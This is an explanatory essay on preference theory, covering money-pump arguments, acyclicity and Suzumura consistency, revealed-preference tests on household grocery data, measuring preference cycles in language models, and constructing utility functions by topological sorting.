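# Acyclic preferences, utility functions and committees of utility maximisers

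## Preferences, trades and exploitation

In decision theory and economics, an agent's preferences are its ranking of options, such as jobs, meals or places to live. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Much of the mathematics of choice replaces this ranking with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Some agents have preferences that no utility function can represent. An agent may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or it may have no settled view of how two options compare, in which case any pair of numbers would misdescribe its preferences.

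The classic objection to circular preferences is that they cost money. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a will pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up with what he started with, but poorer. An agent that cannot compare some options has no equally obvious way to lose money. One proposal describes such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and must all agree to any change. Both ideas require exact definitions of words that people often use loosely, especially "indifferent".

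### Comparing two options, then three

*Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura 2009), a monograph on the theory of choice, defines strict preference, indifference and gaps using a single relation, "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers option x to option y, written x ≻ y, if it ranks x at least as good as y but does not rank y at least as good as x. If it ranks each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. If it ranks neither at least as good as the other, the pair is unranked and there is a gap between them. For any two options x and y, exactly one of these holds: x ≻ y, y ≻ x, indifference or a gap.

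Preferences are complete when they have no gaps. Transitivity requires that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Acyclicity rules out any chain of strict preferences that leads back to its starting point. Suzumura consistency, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976, is weaker than transitivity but stronger than acyclicity. It rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference, but allows cycles of pure indifference. Five rankings of tea, coffee and cocoa illustrate the differences between these properties.

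| Ranking | Complete | Transitive | Suzumura consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ cocoa, tea ≻ cocoa | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tea ≻ coffee; gaps between cocoa and each of them | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ cocoa; gap between tea and cocoa | no | no | yes | yes |
| Tea ≻ coffee; indifferent between cocoa and each of them | yes | no | no | yes |
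| Tea ≻ coffee, coffee ≻ cocoa, cocoa ≻ tea | yes | no | no | no |

The ranking in which cocoa ties with both other drinks contains only one strict preference, for tea over coffee, but a person who holds it can still be exploited. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) identified the problem with rankings of this kind in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. Someone who is indifferent between neighbouring options will swap his way from the first to the last, even though he prefers the first. He will trade tea for cocoa and cocoa for coffee without complaint, then pay to get his tea back.

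That is a money pump, a sequence of trades that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have kept, even though its preferences allow each trade. Bossert and Suzumura describe consistency as exactly the property an agent needs to avoid one. They assume that an agent is willing to trade whenever it ends up at least as well off as before. An agent that refuses equal swaps avoids the money pump in the drinks example, but a seller could induce it to trade by adding a cent to each equal swap, then recover the two cents in the last trade if the agent prefers tea to coffee strongly enough.

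Bossert and Suzumura also prove that consistency and transitivity are equivalent for complete preferences, assuming that every option is at least as good as itself. Under this assumption, consistency is weaker than transitivity only when some pairs of options are unranked.

### Telling a gap from a tie

If an agent sometimes picks x and sometimes y, or flips a coin between them, it could be indifferent or it could have a gap in its preferences. The standard way to tell which is to improve one option slightly and offer the choice again.

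The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses two cases to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. In the first, an agent chooses between two pots, each holding ten dollar bills, and prefers neither. Adding a bill to one pot makes the agent prefer that pot, and removing a bill makes it prefer the other. Since any small change creates a preference, the agent was indifferent. In the second, the agent chooses between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. It again prefers neither, but adding a dollar to the egg may still leave it with no preference. If so, the agent had a gap in its preferences and was not indifferent.

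Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book defending the standard axioms of rational choice, calls such changes sweetenings and sourings, and explains why the distinction between ties and gaps needs them. Suppose an agent satisfies expected utility theory, meaning that it ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility. Relabelling all its ties as gaps, with no other change, would make it no easier to exploit, and for practical purposes it would be the same agent. Gustafsson therefore stipulates that two options are separated by a gap only if the agent would still have no preference between them after at least some small worsening of one of them. If any worsening would create a preference, he treats the pair as a tie.

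He then assumes that if a gap between two options persists after some small worsening of one, it also persists after some small worsening of the other. He reasons that a gap reflects some perplexity about how the options compare, and that this perplexity should work the same way whichever option is worsened. That seems plausible for the egg and the album, but it is a substantive claim about rational agents that someone could deny.

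One small improvement that leaves the agent undecided is enough to show a gap. But a large improvement can settle the choice even when there is a gap. Most people would choose the egg if it came with a million dollars, for example. So an improvement that tips the choice shows little until the tester has tried smaller ones.

### Trades and losses

The arguments about exploitation use a very simple market. The agent holds one option, someone offers it another in exchange, and it accepts or declines. Another offer may follow. An option's description includes any money paid, so "tea, having paid five cents" is a slightly worse option than tea. The agent accepts when it strictly prefers what it would get, and declines when it strictly prefers what it has. If there is a gap between the two options, its preferences allow either answer. Under the committee proposal, the agent then keeps what it holds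 by default.

Under this default, the small-improvement test consists of two offers. The agent declines the album plus a dollar when it holds the egg, and declines the egg plus a dollar when it holds the album. If it held either of the two pots of money instead, it would accept the other pot plus a dollar.

Money-pump arguments depend on two background assumptions. The first is that if an agent has x ≻ y, it still prefers x at some small price to y. Without this, as Gustafsson notes, an agent could avoid every money pump by never being willing to pay for anything. The second is that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the offers. Davidson and colleagues treat a preference as a standing disposition for which particular choices are evidence, so a man who changed his mind halfway through has shown no inconsistency. They would count the same job before and after the change as two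 different options.

Their own example of a pump concerns a Mr. S., to whom a department head offers three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate, because the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh rank. Each judgement is sensible on its own, but together they leave him with no rational choice, since whichever post he picks, he prefers another. The department head can exploit this by letting him move from assistant to associate for $25, then to full for another $25, and then offering to move him back to assistant, which he prefers to full. If the third move also costs $25, he is back where he began and $75 poorer.

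Mr. S. suffers a sure loss because he ends with something worse than what he held at the start and could have kept. In a missed gain, which is milder, the agent ends no worse off than it began, but worse off than it could have been by answering the offers differently. The term "dominated strategy" covers both cases, and means a plan whose result the agent likes less than the result of another available plan.

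Gustafsson counts sure losses as a sign of irrationality, but not missed gains. His reason is that a seller might offer an endless series of trades, each adding a little money, on the condition that anyone who accepts them all must hand everything back and pay a penalty. Wherever the agent stops, one more trade would have been better. So everyone who prefers more money to less misses a gain here, and there is nothing wrong with that preference. This is a good point, but it depends on the series being endless. With finitely many plans and no cycle of strict preferences, some plan is always undominated, and an agent that picks a dominated one has done badly by its own preferences.

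Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational. Mr. S. does not know which offers are coming. If he did, he could stop partway, and exploiting him would take a more carefully designed sequence of offers.

### Four pizzas

The researcher John Wentworth gives a small example of an agent with a gap in its preferences. The agent chooses among four pizzas: plain, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It likes the pizza with both toppings best and plain least. It has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom, which means that if it holds either one, it will not swap it for the other, even if it is offered a little money as well.

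The agent ranks five of the six pairs on the menu. Its preferences are transitive, and so also acyclic and Suzumura consistent, but they are not complete. Of the twelve possible swaps (each pair can go either way), it accepts five and declines seven. It declines five because the pizza on offer is worse. The other two are the swaps between mushroom and pepperoni, which it doesn't rank, and an observer could easily misread these refusals. An agent that holds pepperoni and turns down mushroom may just like pepperoni better. The observer can rule this out only by seeing the agent also turn down pepperoni when it holds mushroom.

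No single utility function fits this agent. If mushroom has a higher number than pepperoni, the agent should swap pepperoni for mushroom, but it refuses. If they have the same number, a few cents should be enough to make it swap, but they aren't.

The gap also doesn't by itself make the agent lose anything it already has. If the agent keeps its current pizza by default, it will never trade down to a worse one. But it can miss a gain. Suppose it holds pepperoni, and the seller will trade the pizza with both toppings only for mushroom. If the agent considers the offers one at a time, it declines mushroom and never gets to the better pizza. By looking ahead, it could have accepted both trades and ended up with its favourite.

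### Two claims and where they come from

The older claim is that acyclic preferences yield a utility function. For a finite menu, this is true in a limited sense. If there are no cycles, there is always a way to number the options so that a strictly preferred option gets the higher number. For the pizzas, plain could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. But these numbers also rank mushroom above pepperoni, which the agent does not. How closely such numbers can match the agent's preferences depends on whether those preferences have gaps.

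The newer claim is that an agent whose preferences are acyclic but have gaps can be described as a committee of utility maximisers who must agree unanimously. In the pizza example, one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto a change.

The older claim draws on the money-pump arguments of the 1950s. Davidson and colleagues, who credit Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with inspiring the department head's trades, were looking for formal conditions for a rational ranking. One of their conditions was that the agent can compare every pair of options. They knew this might seem excessive, and asked whether it makes sense to say that the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*. They therefore applied the theory only to sets of options that the agent can compare. This is a reasonable way to set up a theory, but it excludes gaps by restricting which options the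 theory covers. The department head's trades don't show that a rational agent would have no gaps.

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) turned the argument into a prediction about artificial intelligence. He thought it was hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history would obey a list of axioms, and much easier to argue that it would lose something by breaking them. So he replaced the axioms with "vulnerabilities", ways of using up resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example of a circular vulnerability is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and uses up time and fuel driving round the loop. He argued that a system able to modify itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them, and that a system with none left must behave as a rational economic agent, with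 a utility function and probabilities for its beliefs. His paper of the same year, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as the design on which self-improving systems converge. Gaps in preferences threaten the step from "no vulnerabilities" to "has a utility function", and Thornley has since argued that no theorem supports it.

Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* is the source of both the committee claim and the pizza example. He kept the idea that selection pressure removes cycles but dropped the assumption that what remains must be a single maximiser. He was partly motivated by systems, especially financial markets, that seem very hard to exploit but do not in general have a utility function, because the trades they will accept depend on how they reached their present state. His argument covers only options whose outcomes are certain. He conjectured that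 something similar holds under uncertainty, but left the question open.

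## Checking preferences for cycles, and what a cycle costs

The department head's scheme works on any agent with circular preferences. Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, holds C, and will always pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It pays $1 to swap C for B, $1 to swap B for A, and $1 to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again and $3 less.

The problem is easier to see if each option includes the money paid. The agent holds C, then B − $1, then A − $2, then C − $3, and it strictly prefers each of these to the one before. But it also prefers C to C − $3, because C − $3 is the same thing with $3 less. So its preferences over these four options form a cycle too. If it would still pay a dollar for each trade in a second round, it loses another $3.

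Cyclic preferences needn't come from confusion. Majority voting is their best-known source, but Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, retells an example in which they come from imperfect eyesight. Three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments each hold a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can't tell close shades apart, and prefers one shade to another only when he can see a difference. Between boxes 1 and 2 he sees a difference only in the blue balls, and prefers box 2. Between 2 and 3 he sees it only in the green balls, and prefers box 3. Between 3 and 1 he sees it only in the red balls, and prefers box 1. Choosing the box that looks better in one colour and no worse in the others seems sensible, but it gives him a cycle.

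### Why acyclic preferences are safe

Conversely, this kind of loss is impossible without a cycle. Suppose an agent's preferences over options, money included, are acyclic, and it accepts a trade only when it strictly prefers what it would get. Call its successive holdings x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. The agent preferred each holding to the one before, so xₙ ≻ xₙ₋₁ ≻ … ≻ x₁ ≻ x₀. If it ends with its original option and less money, then xₙ is x₀ minus some amount. The agent prefers more money to less, so x₀ ≻ xₙ. Adding this to the chain gives the cycle x₀ ≻ xₙ ≻ … ≻ x₀, which contradicts the assumption that its preferences are acyclic.

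The same reasoning shows that the agent never ends up with an option it likes less than one it held earlier. It also never holds the same option twice, so on a menu of k options it makes at most k − 1 trades. If its preferences have gaps, it may finish with an option it doesn't rank against the one it started with.

The words "money included" matter because someone can have no cycle among the goods themselves and still lose money. Suppose a woman will pay $2 to swap tea for coffee, but will accept $1 to swap back. On a menu of just tea and coffee, she has one preference, for coffee, and one preference can't form a cycle. She has a cycle only when the menu includes the payments. If she starts with tea, she will pay $2 for coffee, then accept $1 to go back to tea, which leaves her with tea again and $1 less.

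### Trades between options the agent ranks as equal

The proof fails if the agent also accepts swaps between options it ranks as equal, like the drinker who traded tea for cocoa and cocoa for coffee. Each holding is then only guaranteed to be at least as good as the one before, and acyclicity is not enough to stop the agent from returning to its original option poorer. Suzumura consistency is enough, because it rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. If the agent did return poorer, the chain of holdings plus x₀ ≻ xₙ would form such a cycle.

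In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this property Strong Acyclicity, and he wants to defend it even for agents that refuse equal swaps. One of his methods slightly worsens some options to turn the ties into strict preferences, which works only if any worsening breaks a tie. His other method combines the options into gambles. For example, a ball drawn from an urn could decide which drink each gamble gives the same drinker, who prefers tea to coffee and ranks cocoa equal to both.

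| Gamble | Red ball | White ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | tea | coffee | cocoa |
| G₂ | coffee | cocoa | tea |
| G₃ | cocoa | tea | coffee |

If the ball is red, G₁ pays tea and G₂ pays coffee, so G₁ does better. If it is white or blue, the two gambles pay drinks that the agent ranks as equal. So the agent should prefer G₁ to G₂. Similarly, G₂ beats G₃ on blue and ties elsewhere, and G₃ beats G₁ on white and ties elsewhere. The agent now has the strict cycle G₁ ≻ G₂ ≻ G₃ ≻ G₁, although its preferences among the drinks contain no strict cycle. The argument assumes only that one gamble is better than another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some case that might happen.

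### A test for cycles

These definitions give a mechanical test for any finite menu.

1. Draw a point for each option, with any payment counted as part of the option.
2. For each strict preference x ≻ y, draw an arrow from y to x, which is the direction in which the agent would trade. For indifference, draw an arrow each way. For a gap, draw nothing.
3. To test for acyclicity, ignore the arrows for indifference. Find an option with no arrow leading out of it, meaning that the agent prefers nothing on the menu to it, and delete it. Repeat. If this removes every option, there is no cycle. If some options remain and each has an arrow to another, following the arrows must eventually lead back to an option already visited.
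4. To test for Suzumura consistency, restore all the arrows. For each strict arrow from y to x, search for a path from x back to y along arrows of either kind. Any such path completes a money pump against an agent that accepts equal swaps.

In the drinks example the only strict arrow runs from coffee to tea, so the menu passes step 3. It fails step 4 because a path leads from tea through cocoa back to coffee. Warshall's algorithm is a standard way to do all the searches at once. It takes each option k in turn and, wherever arrows lead from i to k and from k to j, adds an arrow from i to j. With n options this takes about n³ operations, which is quick even for hundreds of options.

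If the agent has a strict preference between every two options, checking every set of three is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three options and starts x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₃. If x₃ ≻ x₁, these three already form a cycle. If x₁ ≻ x₃, leaving out x₂ gives a shorter one. Either way there is a shorter cycle, so the shortest cannot have more than three options. When there are gaps, checking sets of three can miss a cycle. For example, if a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a, with a gap between a and c and another between b and d, there is a cycle of four options and none of three.

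The hardest part of the test is often step 1, deciding what counts as a single option. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses a case from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would seem cowardly. His preferences form a cycle if "home" is a single option, but not if "home when the alternative was Rome" and "home when the alternative was mountaineering" are separate options.

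If an analyst can split options this freely, they can explain away any cycle, so acyclicity rules nothing out. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. On his view, Maurice can rationally care about being a coward, but not about which trip was on offer. So the test should include "home, without being a coward" as an option, and Maurice has a cycle only if he would still choose mountaineering over that. This seems the right way to handle the case, but someone must first decide what it is reasonable to care about before drawing the graph.

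### An agent that looks ahead

The agent at the start of this section, like Mr. S., took each offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who foresees the later trades can stop the money pump.

Rabinowicz makes the objection precise with backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would do at the last offer, uses that prediction to decide about the offer before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose the agent knows that it will get three offers and that a refusal ends the trading. At the last offer it would hold A − $2 and accept C − $3, which it prefers. At the second offer it would hold B − $1 and decline, because it prefers B − $1 to the C − $3 it would end up with if it accepted. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to B − $1 and declining leaves it with C. It prefers B − $1, so it pays one dollar for B and stops there.

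Rabinowicz shows that this holds for cycles of any length. An agent that correctly predicts its own choices will start trading only if it prefers what it will end up with to what it has now, so it never finishes worse off than it began. For a while he thought this fully answered the money pump.

He then found a pump that works on such an agent. The seller has three rounds and repeats any offer that the agent refuses. The agent's final holding depends only on how many trades it makes: C after none, B − $1 after one, A − $2 after two and C − $3 after three. In the last round it will accept, since each trade gives it something it prefers. It knows this in the second round, so accepting there means one more trade in total than declining. It always prefers one more, so it accepts. In the first round, accepting leads to C − $3 and declining leads to A − $2, and it prefers C − $3, so it accepts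 again. The agent foresees all of this and still loses $3, because the seller repeats any offer it refuses.

A weak point in this argument is that it requires the agent to trust its future choices even after it has done something irrational. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepts the first offer, it will get muddled and refuse everything after that, ending with B − $1. If it declines, it expects to choose sensibly and get A − $2. It should then decline, since it prefers A − $2. The agent distrusts only the choices it would make after accepting, which is the irrational move, and it isn't obvious that a rational agent must trust itself at that point.

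### Paying up front

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, remove the weak point by reversing the order of the offers. In the letters used here, the agent holds C and knows that three offers are coming:

1. Pay $1 and keep C, with no further offers.
2. If it declines that, swap C for A, with no further offers.
3. If it declines that too, swap C for B.

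At the third offer, the agent would take B, which it prefers to C. So at the second, it is choosing between A and B, and it would take A. That makes the first offer a choice between C − $1 and A. The agent prefers C to A by at least a dollar, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept C for free by declining all three offers.

Here every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the agent never has to assume that it will choose rationally after an irrational move. Suppose, for contradiction, that it is rational to decline the first offer. Then the agent is still rational at the second offer. Suppose it is rational to decline that too. Then the agent would take B at the third offer. But it prefers A, which it could have had at the second, so declining the second offer was irrational. The agent would therefore take A at the second offer. But it prefers C − $1 to A, so declining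 the first offer was also irrational.

| Scheme | What an agent with foresight does | What the argument assumes about later choices |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal ends the trading | Pays $1 for B and stops | The scheme fails |
| The seller repeats refused offers | Makes all three trades and loses $3 | The agent stays rational, and trusts itself to, even after irrational moves |
| Payment comes first | Pays $1 to keep C | The agent stays rational, and trusts itself to, after rational moves |

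The upfront scheme also works for longer cycles. The seller first offers to let the agent pay to keep what it has, then offers the other options in order. If a one-cent difference in price never changes the agent's preferences, however much it has already paid, a long enough series of offers will make it pay over a million dollars at the first offer.

Gustafsson lists several assumptions that the argument needs besides the one that a preference survives some small price. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something one could keep for free. What is rational at a given moment must depend only on the options still open. Preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation must be irrational even if the agent never faces that situation. The series of offers must also be possible, which it may not be if the options can't follow one another in the right order.

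Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for transitivity, but his arguments for acyclicity and Strong Acyclicity work without it. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore still be open to this pump if its preferences also contain a cycle. Whether gaps alone expose an agent to a pump is a separate dispute.

Critics most often reject the assumption about options still open. Edward McClennen proposed that an agent should be resolute, meaning that it should make a plan and stick to it. A resolute agent plans to decline all three offers and keeps C. But at the third offer it must turn down B, even though it prefers B to C and nothing else is at stake. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. Someone predicting how a system will behave still has to allow for resoluteness, because a program that commits to declining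 the offers and then declines them loses nothing, whether or not it is rational.

### Whether cycles are irrational and whether they disappear

Even a money pump that always works might not show that cycles are irrational. Rabinowicz argues that a preference can be well grounded and still be costly to hold. He compares this to someone who expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical about some claim. This person is right not to adopt that future opinion now, but a persistent bookmaker can exploit the difference between his present and future opinions to sell him bets that together lose money whatever happens. The ornament buyer may be in a similar position, since each of his comparisons is well grounded. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave open whether cycles are irrational, but in his own later book Gustafsson says they are.

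Gustafsson had earlier tried to make the case against cyclic preferences without any trades. Someone with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A who must choose once from all three will prefer something else whatever he picks, and this looks like a defect in itself. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers when all three are available. Given all three choices, Maurice could happily go to Rome, because with Rome on the list, not going mountaineering would seem cultured and not cowardly. He need not regret his choice, even though his pairwise preferences are cyclic. This reply works against the single-choice argument but not against the upfront pump, where the agent only ever compares two results at a time.

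A separate claim is that selection removes systems with cyclic preferences, whether through competition, training or a system's changes to itself. Omohundro's prediction about self-improving AI and Wentworth's committee argument both depend on a claim of this kind. Gustafsson's argument doesn't support it, and he says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cycles are likely to do harm. His argument requires only one possible money pump, however rare, whereas the effect of selection depends on how often losses occur and how large they are. If no one ever makes the offers that lead round a cycle, the cycle causes no losses for selection to act on.

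A dispute between Gustafsson and the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows how far apart these claims are. Ahmed defends agents that avoid any choice which could lead, by permissible steps, to a result they wouldn't pick from the full list. Such an agent refuses to pay up front. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows it to be irrational. Ahmed responds that, irrational or not, it avoids exploitation, and Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question. It is highly relevant to selection, which acts on what systems lose. (Gustafsson also builds a longer pump, using gambles, that does take money from Ahmed's agents.)

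On the other hand, selection can act against cyclic preferences even when nobody exploits them. Omohundro's driver, for example, wastes fuel going round three cities, and a system that takes each choice as it comes will lose resources in a loop like that. Selection against cycles therefore seems plausible where a system meets the same loop often and loses a lot on each lap. It is much less plausible where the losses are small, the cycles are rare, or the system notices that it is back where it started and stops. One can try to measure how large the losses would be.

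### Cycles in grocery shopping

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, estimated how much money someone could in theory take from ordinary households. Economists infer households' preferences from their purchases. If a household buys basket x when basket y would have cost no more, it reveals that it ranks x at least as high as y. If y would have cost less, it reveals a strict preference for x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) in effect applies Suzumura consistency to these comparisons, ruling out any loop that contains a strict one.

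Suppose bread costs $1 and milk $2 in January, and a household buys one loaf and two cartons for $5. In February the prices are swapped, and it buys two loaves and one carton, again for $5. In each month the other month's basket would have cost only $4, so the household has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other. Someone who bought the February basket at January prices and the January basket at February prices would pay $8 in total. They could sell both baskets to the household for a total of $10, each in the month the household wanted it. The profit is $2, or 20 percent of what the household spent over the two months.

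That percentage is the money pump index. For a loop of n baskets x¹, …, xⁿ bought at prices p¹, …, pⁿ, with xⁿ⁺¹ standing for x¹ again, it is

Σ pᵏ · (xᵏ − xᵏ⁺¹) / Σ pᵏ · xᵏ.

The supermarket scanner data covered the food purchases of 494 households at four stores in a Midwestern American city from June 1991 to June 1993. The economists grouped these purchases into 26 four-week periods. They found at least one loop of two periods for 395 households, and including loops of three and four periods added just one more household. So 80 percent of households broke the axiom, but those that did had on average only three inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325. The losses were also small, with an average index of about 6 percent, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213.

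Echenique and colleagues then asked whether errors in the data could explain even this. They had used shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. When they used the spread of coupon discounts to estimate the size of the error, they could not reject the hypothesis of rationality for any household. They rejected it in about 5 percent of cases after cutting the assumed error to a fifth of that size. They acknowledge that the test rejects too rarely, so these results are weaker evidence for rational shopping than they seem. Grouping products into brands and weeks into months can also create loops that weren't in the original choices.

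To check the method, the economists replaced the real purchases with random ones with the same total cost. Oddly, only three or four households per simulation broke the axiom, against 396 in the real data. They conclude that random behaviour is a poor benchmark because it can look very much like rational behaviour. A low count of cycles is therefore not enough to show that someone has consistent preferences.

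They also report larger losses among households that were older, poorer, less educated or smaller, though in their regressions only the estimates for income and household size are significant at the 5 percent level. They compared ice cream purchases across seasons to look for changing tastes, which can resemble a cycle, and found no sign of them. The average index was 1.5 percent between summer and winter, and 2.2 percent between winter and spring.

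Checking whether a household has any loop is quick, but calculating the cost of every loop is not. Twenty-six periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ loops, so the study stopped at loops of four periods. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that the mean and median index are computationally hard to calculate, and so impractical for large datasets. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of the money pump, each corresponding to its own notion of utility maximisation, and explains in what senses the amount of money pumped measures a consumer's departure from them.

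The seller who takes money from these households is hypothetical, and the economists take no side on whether real sellers would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. But it is hard to believe that selection removes every cycle, because most of the households had one, and a seller would have needed to know their future purchases to take a few dollars a month from them.

### Cycles in language models

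A researcher can ask a language model to compare every pair of options on a list, which is much more direct than inferring preferences from grocery purchases. *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this with large language models, computes utilities from their preferences, and argues that the models have coherent value systems and don't merely parrot biases in their training data.

Checking for cycles directly tests a claim of coherence only if the researcher checks the raw answers. Computed utilities are numbers, which can't form a cycle, so when a utility function is fitted to cyclic answers, the cycles are hidden in the fitting errors. The share of cycles also needs a baseline. If a model chose between each pair of options by tossing a coin, its answers about any three options would follow one of eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles. Random answers therefore produce cycles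 in a quarter of all triples on average, so a model with cycles in a tenth of them would be doing better than chance but would be far from consistent.

The way the researcher asks the questions can create cycles too. Suppose a model has no preferences among A, B and C and always picks whichever option comes first. Asked about A or B, then B or C, then C or A, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. The researcher can detect this by asking each question in both orders, because the model's answer changes with the order.

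A model with no cycles in its preferences might still leave some pairs unranked. If it must name a winner for every pair, its answers can't show this. Finding out would take the small-improvement test, with the model free to decline to choose.

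## Building a utility function when there are no cycles

The test for cycles repeatedly deletes an option to which the agent prefers no remaining option. If it deletes them all, the order of deletion gives a numbering, with the highest number for the first option deleted. It is easier to start from the bottom, with an option that the agent prefers to no other, and count up. Computer scientists call this procedure topological sorting, and *Why Subagents?* uses it to assign numbers to a finite set of options when the preferences have no cycles.

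1. Merge any options that the agent ranks as equal. If x is equal to y and y is equal to z, all three go in one group, and from then on the group counts as a single option. One group is better than another if the agent strictly prefers some member of the first to some member of the second.
2. Find an option with nothing below it, meaning that the agent doesn't prefer it to anything else still on the menu. Give it the number 0 and remove it.
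3. Do the same with what remains, using the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, until nothing is left.

Without cycles, the procedure never gets stuck, for the same reason as in the test for cycles. If every remaining option were preferred to another remaining one, repeatedly moving to a worse option would eventually lead back to one already visited, which would be a cycle.

The numbers also preserve every strict preference. If x ≻ y, then x has something below it as long as y is on the menu, so y must go first and gets the lower number.

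Merging options in Step 1 might create a cycle between groups, or put two options in the same group even though the agent strictly prefers one to the other. In either case, the ties and strict preferences involved would form a cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles, so an agent with ties needs it, whereas acyclicity is enough for an agent without ties.

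In the four-pizza example, plain is the only pizza with nothing below it, so it gets 0. Once plain is gone, pepperoni and mushroom both have nothing below them, and the procedure can remove either one, or remove both together and give them the same number.

| Pizza | Pepperoni goes first | Mushroom goes first | Both go together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 1 |
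| Both toppings | 3 | 3 | 2 |

### What the numbers leave out

Each column of this table is a Richter–Peleg utility. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, define this as a numbering that gives a strictly preferred option the higher number and gives equal numbers to options the agent ranks as equal. The definition places no condition on unranked pairs. Wentworth didn't know of a standard term and called it "weak utility". Andrikopoulos (2020), in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*, traces the idea to Robert Aumann's work on preferences over gambles. The name comes from Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg, who also developed the idea.

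An observer who has only the numbers can't fully recover the preferences. If x has a higher number than y, the agent doesn't prefer y to x, but it might prefer x to y or leave the pair unranked. If the numbers are equal, the agent has no strict preference, and the pair could be a tie or a gap.

The numbers are still enough for choosing one option from a menu. If the agent picks the option with the highest number, it won't prefer any other option on the menu, because an option it preferred would have a higher number.

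They are not good enough for predicting trades, because the first two columns each predict a swap that the agent refuses. *Why Subagents?* objects that weak utility treats the missing preference as existing but unknown, when the agent may prefer to keep whatever it has. Gorno and Monteiro consider an analyst who has seen only some of an agent's comparisons and wants an index that agrees with all of them. Both positions are reasonable, but they apply to different cases. Any of the three columns might turn out to be right if nobody has offered the agent a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, but the first two are wrong if it has refused the swap in both directions.

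The set of all possible numberings keeps the information that a single numbering loses. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, discuss the ways of numbering n options from 1 to n, with no two sharing a number, so that every strict preference is respected. In their example, x₂ is above x₁, and x₄ is above everything. There is no strict preference between x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, so x₃ can be numbered 1, 2 or 3. In all three resulting numberings, x₂ is above x₁. But x₃ is above x₁ in two of them and below it in the other, which shows that there is no strict preference between x₃ and x₁. The drawback is that there can be a great many numberings, such as 3,628,800 for ten options with no preferences among them.

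### When the agent strictly ranks every pair

If the agent has a strict preference between every two options, acyclicity implies transitivity. Suppose x ≻ y ≻ z. The agent must rank x and z, and z ≻ x would complete a cycle, so x ≻ z.

In this case the numbers determine the preferences completely. If x has a higher number than y, the agent doesn't prefer y to x, and since it must prefer one of them, it prefers x. There is also only one possible order of removal, because the agent prefers one of any two remaining options to the other. An option's number is how many others it beats.

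If forced-choice questions make a language model name a winner for every pair of options, and its answers contain no cycle, then a utility function fits its answers. The answers are complete because the questions require a choice for every pair.

Only the order of the numbers matters here. Replacing 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 0, 1, 50 and 1,000 wouldn't change any of the agent's choices. Choices between gambles also depend on the sizes of the differences between the numbers, which a ranking of guaranteed outcomes doesn't determine.

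### When some options are tied

With ties, acyclic preferences may have no utility function even if there are no gaps. Suppose x ≻ y ≻ z, but the agent ranks x and z as equal. The two strict preferences don't form a cycle, but a utility function u would need u(x) > u(y) > u(z) and u(z) = u(x), which is impossible. A Richter–Peleg utility has to meet the same requirements, so it can't exist either.

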